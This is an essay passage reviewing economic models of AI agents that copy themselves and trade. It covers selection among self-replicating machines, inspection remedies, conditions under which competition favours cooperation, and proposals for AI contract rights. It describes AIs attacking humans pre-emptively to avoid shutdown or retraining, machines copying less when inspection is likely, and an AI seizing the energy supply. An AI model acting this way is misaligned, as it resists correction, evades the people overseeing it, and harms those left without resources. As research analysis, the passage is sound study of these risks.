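Hadfield and Koh point out that language models learn from economics textbooks and from accounts of how people behave. Imitation would explain why the models share some human biases, such as steep discounting of short delays. It could also explain how GPT-3.5 scored higher than people. Suppose three people have the same preferences, but each independently makes a mistake in 10 percent of choices. A model that copies the majority will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But imitation does not guarantee consistency,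 because when people have different preferences, the majority's choices can form a cycle, as in Bales's example of the company board.

The rewards used in training could remove such cycles, because the standard method of training on human ratings first fits a single score to each answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that this method assumes more consistency than the revealed-preference test requires.

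Rewards for accuracy can have a similar effect, at least on the consistency of beliefs. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding a model for good forecasts made its probabilities harder to exploit, although the training did not aim at consistency.

Larger models have fewer cycles, but the effect of scale is harder to isolate because larger models usually also learn from more text and undergo different training afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings of larger models also resemble one another more closely, and suspect that overlapping training text is the reason. Researchers could separate the causes by testing models of different sizes trained on the same text, and by testing each one before and after training with rewards. Wang and colleagues could not make the before-and-after comparison because they had no access to the models from before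 reward training.

They did find preferences that rewards do not easily explain. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models chose the shorter one more often if the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was greater in more capable models, even though developers have good reason to train models to do tedious work. The models may be imitating people, who often write about how much they dislike such work.

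## Artificial agents that copy themselves and trade

Language models choose fairly consistently without having reproduced, but they own nothing and do not decide how many copies of themselves will run. Artificial agents that owned property and controlled their own copying could meet the first three premises of the selection argument, and selection could then change how they behave. Vallier points out that cloud platforms already let developers start and stop large populations of AI agents on demand. But people own and pay for the computers these agents run on, so the populations still depend on human support.

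Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* described an earlier version of such an economy, in which human minds are copied into software. When copying is cheap, wages fall towards the cost of running one more copy. If a copy earns $5 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, its owner gains by making more, and the extra workers push the wage down until it is close to $1.

### Machines that make machines

Hanson's copies start out with human wants, but the machines in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) inherit only a rule for dividing their output. Each machine consists of hardware and the software that runs it. People decide how much electricity each machine gets from a fixed total supply, and the software determines what the machine makes with it. A machine of type h first makes up to h copies of itself, including its software, and then makes goods for people. Hardware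 lasts for one period, so a machine must leave one copy to keep the population constant.

Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and a machine with e units of electricity produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output. Each unit of output can be either a new machine or a unit of consumer goods.

| Machines | Electricity per machine | Output per machine | Total output | Left for people after replacing the machines |
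|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 2.67 | 133 | 83 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 200 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 267 | 67 |
| 300 | 0.33 | 1 | 300 | 0 |

People get the most from 100 machines of type 1, each of which makes one copy and one unit of goods. Ely and Szentes ask whether this arrangement would survive a small software error that made a few machines copy themselves more often. The answer depends on what buyers know about the software.

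### Transparent software

If buyers can read the software perfectly, each type of machine can have its own price. If a unit of goods costs $1, a unit of electricity also costs $1 in the efficient economy. A firm buys a type 1 machine for $1 and a unit of electricity for $1. It sells the copy for $1 and the goods for $1, so it breaks even.

Suppose an error produces a machine of type 1.5, and buyers pay nothing for machines like it. With one unit of electricity, it would make 1.5 worthless copies and half a unit of goods. Its owner would earn $0.50 and pay $1 for the electricity. Using more or less electricity would also lose money, so the owner leaves the machine unplugged and the type dies out.

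Transparency does not guarantee this result. The efficient economy is also in equilibrium if every type of machine costs $1, because firms then earn as much from a copy as from a unit of goods. A type 1.5 machine would get as much electricity as any other, and its type would grow by 50 percent per generation. Ely and Szentes prove only that some sets of prices stop machines that copy too much.

### Opaque software

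If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines have the same price and get the same amount of electricity. In that case, a type that makes 1.01 copies grows by 1 percent per generation relative to type 1. Since 1.01⁴⁶³ is about 100, its ratio to type 1 rises a hundredfold in about 463 generations, or about 15 months if a generation lasts a day. If the type starts as one machine in 10,000, it makes up about 1 percent of the population by then and half after 926 generations.

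Types that copy even more can displace this one in turn. As machines multiply, each gets less electricity. In the example, growth stops at 300 machines, when each has just enough electricity to replace itself and nothing is left for people.

Ely and Szentes prove that this kind of outcome is the only stable equilibrium. No type can make more than one copy, because one unit is a machine's entire output. Reintroducing type 1 machines would not help, since they too would make one copy and have no electricity left for goods. The proof does not establish how long the economy would take to reach this point.

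Nobody in this economy steals or breaks a contract. The machines, unlike those in Hendrycks's argument, do not have to be selfish or deceptive. People own all the firms and electricity. But no firm will pay for electricity that yields no goods, so the price of electricity falls to zero and its owners cannot buy anything. The first welfare theorem does not protect them, because buyers do not know what they are buying.

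### Noisy signals

In the third case, buyers see roughly how many copies a machine made. Let a be the largest possible error and G(x) the probability that the error is at most x. Machines of type 1 never produce a signal above 1 + a, so a higher signal exposes a machine that copies too much. Suppose buyers then scrap all its copies. If there is enough electricity to make h copies, the growth factor of type h is

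h · G(1 + a − h)

The table assumes that a is 0.1 and that the probability density of errors falls linearly with their size, reaching zero at 0.1.

| Copies made | Chance of detection | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.001 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |

Buyers stop the machines that make 1.05 copies but not those that make 1.01. Halving the number of extra copies halves a machine's advantage but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter. A small enough advantage therefore always outweighs the penalty. Ely and Szentes conclude that the only stable equilibrium is still the one in which people get nothing, however precise the signals are.

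Precision affects the speed of the process, which the theorem does not address. In this example, the type that makes 1.01 copies needs about 930 generations for a hundredfold gain. If the largest error were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the fastest-growing type would make about 1.0001 copies and need about 92,000 generations.

The proof also requires the errors to have a continuous density, so that the largest errors are very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1.01 copies would have a 5 percent chance of being detected, and its type would shrink by about 4 percent per generation.

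### Whether people could audit the machines

The model's most important assumption is that people cannot rewrite the software. They can switch machines off, which Ely and Szentes describe as a best case for humans. But once all the machines copy without limit, switching some off would not restore production for people. If people switched off 200 of the 300 machines, the other 100 would have enough electricity to make two units each, and they would use all of it to make copies.

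People might also be able to detect a change in the software without understanding what the software does. Ely and Szentes suggest that the altered machines could come from an error in uploading the code. An inspector could find such an error by comparing a machine's code with an approved version, which would expose a small change as easily as a large one. Random inspections of 1 percent of machines would then be enough to stop a type that makes 1.01 copies, because 1.01 × 0.99 is slightly less than 1. Types with a smaller advantage would shrink even faster.

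Records of ancestry would also help. In the model, a machine's price depends on one noisy signal from the machine that made it. In the example with a maximum error of 0.1, if buyers could average the signals of 1,000 relatives, an excess of 0.01 copies would be nearly eight times the standard error.

These remedies work less well if each generation of software is newly trained, because there is then no approved code to compare it with. They also fail if the approved version already copies itself too much, or if the inspectors are machines of the same type. Ely and Szentes expect more complex software would only give machines more ways to spread. For example, a machine could copy itself less when someone was likely to inspect it.

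### Vallier's theory of copying agents

The machines in this model follow a fixed rule and do not choose how often to copy themselves. In a December 2025 preprint, Vallier studies the strategic replicators described earlier, lineages that use copies of themselves as temporary workers and decide how many to run. Selection favours the lineages that earn the highest return on their computing resources.

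Under one of Vallier's seven "laws", average fitness rises as selection removes inferior types, provided that types do not affect one another's fitness too strongly. Without this condition, average fitness can fall, as it did in the earlier example of altruists, who raised everyone's number of offspring.

A lineage will generally use no more kinds of worker than it has binding constraints. Suppose a lineage has 100 units of computing power and 100 units of memory. A planner uses 2 units of computing power and 1 of memory, a coder uses 1 unit of computing power and 2 of memory, and each earns 5. A generalist uses 2 units of both and earns 6. Fifty generalists would earn 300, while 33 planners and 33 coders would earn 330, so the lineage employs only planners and coders.

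Vallier's main theorem about AI safety, the Alignment Impossibility Theorem, is that agents can escape from any stable arrangement if nothing restricts how they change their utility functions, the rules of selection or the way they copy themselves. Vallier concludes that giving AI systems a benevolent personality will fail to align them under selection pressure, and that alignment requires limits on what they can modify.

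The theorem shows that such agents can escape, but not that they will or that it will happen soon. Vallier reports that the proof-checking program Lean has fully verified two of the seven laws. The other five, including the impossibility theorem, rely on standard mathematical results that Vallier entered as axioms. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that real AI systems satisfy those assumptions.

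Someone must also enforce any limits on modification. In Ely and Szentes's market, a 1 percent change to the copying rule is enough to upset the efficient equilibrium, so a limit would help only if an inspector could detect such a change.

### When competition favours cooperation

The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* raises the worry that strong competition among AIs would eliminate every value except the drive to gain resources and reproduce. Beren Millidge's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of a December 2025 talk, disputes that competition must have this effect. Plankton compete intensely in an environment that is much the same everywhere, yet they have evolved into many different forms. When one species becomes very common, others can gain by specialising against it, which limits its advantage.

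Human values also evolved under competition. Millidge argues that kindness and love helped people form groups that could defeat isolated individuals. If competition produced these values once, it might do so again among AIs.

This would happen only under certain conditions, and Millidge lists six. Agents need roughly equal power, gains from cooperating, memory of how others have behaved and a way to communicate. Cheating must be possible, since many human values exist to prevent it. Agents must also be unable to calculate the best action in every situation, so that they rely on general rules such as not stealing.

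AIs might not meet all of these conditions. One AI might become too powerful for the others to control. For example, 20 AIs with 1 unit of power each could together restrain one with 10 units, but not one with 25. AIs with a single fixed goal, such as making paper clips or making staplers, would also have less to trade than people, who want many different things.

AIs could also cooperate without anything like human values. If they could read one another's internal states, they would not need values that discourage cheating. They might even merge into a single agent with a combined goal instead of trading.

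More computing power could remove an agent's need for moral rules. Suppose a theft yields 5 units and the penalty is 50. An agent that can't estimate the risk of punishment may do best by never stealing. An agent that can estimate it precisely will steal whenever the risk is below 10 percent. A more intelligent agent might therefore treat respect as a constraint rather than as a reason.

Copying creates another problem for reputation. If others can identify only individual copies, a lineage can use a new copy for each fraud and then delete that copy. Reputation works only if others can trace each copy to its lineage.

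Millidge suggests these conditions informally and gives no model of how much of each is necessary. Even if AIs met all of them with one another, the resulting cooperation might exclude people. Humans developed friendship and justice among themselves but still farm weaker animals.

### The case for giving AIs contract rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using the law to include humans in this cooperation. They consider AIs that have some goals humans do not share and are strong enough to resist control, but not strong enough to defeat humanity without risk. The law currently treats AI systems as property. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 percent. An AI that expects to be replaced has a reason to attack first, and humans who expect an attack have a reason to strike before it.

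Salib and Goldstein model relations between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma with illustrative payoffs. In the model, humans can attack by switching the AI off, retraining it or taking complete control of it.

| Own choice | Other side does not attack | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Do not attack | 3,000 | 0 |
| Attack | 5,000 | 1,000 |

Both sides attack and each gets 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Legal penalties do not deter the AI, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

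A legal right not to be deleted might not solve the problem either. Suppose humans put an AI to work and give it part of the 5,000 they would otherwise get from attacking it. The AI will do better by attacking unless it gets more than 1,000, and humans will do better by leaving it alone unless they keep more than 3,000. A transfer of 1,500 would work, but if a successful attack were worth only 3,999, no transfer would. Humans might also repeal the right later, since they would gain from it.

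A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would be unenforceable, since a successful attacker could destroy the courts. Salib and Goldstein propose that the law instead enforce ordinary contracts, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. In their model, each side gains 3 units per exchange, so 1,667 exchanges are worth slightly more than the 5,000 units gained from a successful attack. As long as neither side knows when trade will end, both can do better by continuing to trade.

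Contracts would be of little use to an AI without two other rights. It needs the right to own property, or someone could take its earnings. It also needs the right to sue people who harm it, or they could threaten it to get better terms. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy Jewish merchants because it could extort money from them.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are about groups of humans with similar abilities, so they are only weak evidence about how AIs would behave.

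### Objections to the proposal

Salib and Goldstein's payoffs make peace possible but do not guarantee it. A side that is attacked gets 1,000 if it also attacks and nothing if it trades. If long-term trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only when the chance that the other side will also trade is above 1/2. If trade is worth 10,000, the chance has to be above only 1/6. Salib and Goldstein argue that law would help even if it could not force either side to comply, because each side would know what to expect from the other.

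The figure of 1,667 exchanges ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein acknowledge would raise the number needed. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a permanent income is worth 20 times its annual amount, so trade would have to yield more than 250 units a year to be worth more than 5,000. That would take at least 84 exchanges a year.

The model also assumes that an attacker gains 5,000 however long the two sides have traded, although trade makes both richer. If trade yields each side 300 units a year, future trade is always worth 6,000 to each at the same discount rate. After four years, each side could have saved 1,200. An attacker who seized the other side's savings as well as the original 5,000 would get 6,200, which is more than it would gain from continuing to trade.

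Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI may hire people even for work it could do better itself, just as a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour gains by paying an accountant $300 to do a tax return that would take the lawyer half an hour. They are responding to the many commentators who expect humans to have nothing to sell once AIs can do everything better. They cite Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, who wrote in 2024 that AI could eliminate some jobs entirely.

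This reply depends on which resource is scarce. Suppose a person who maintains servers needs 30 kilowatt-hours of energy to live and work, while a robot needs 10 kilowatt-hours and an hour on a computer chip to do the same job. An AI short of chips will hire the person, but one short of energy will use the robot. Salib and Goldstein concede that in the second case the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the energy supply and leave humans without any. Electricity is also the scarce resource in Ely and Szentes's model.

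Copying makes contracts harder to enforce. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player and leave open how the law should tell one AI from another. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a contract, a player gained 2 units by cheating a cooperator, so compensation of 3 was enough to prevent it. If a copy owns only 1 unit, a court can collect only that unit, so the copy gets 4 by cheating instead of 3 by cooperating. To deter this, the law would have to hold the copy's whole lineage liable.

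Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every human right, because they think further rights, such as the right to vote or reproduce, would mostly create dangers for humans. Vallier proves that no voting system can both satisfy standard fairness axioms and prevent agents from gaining influence by copying themselves. If 100 people and one AI voted on how to divide the electricity supply, the AI could win by making 100 copies of itself.

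Property rights could lead to selection among AIs even without a right to reproduce, because an AI could reinvest its earnings under the same decision rule. Suppose two AIs start with equal capital and each earn 10 percent a year on it. One reinvests everything, while the other donates 2 percent of its capital to people each year. After 100 years, the first has about six times as much as the second, even if both have honoured every contract they signed.
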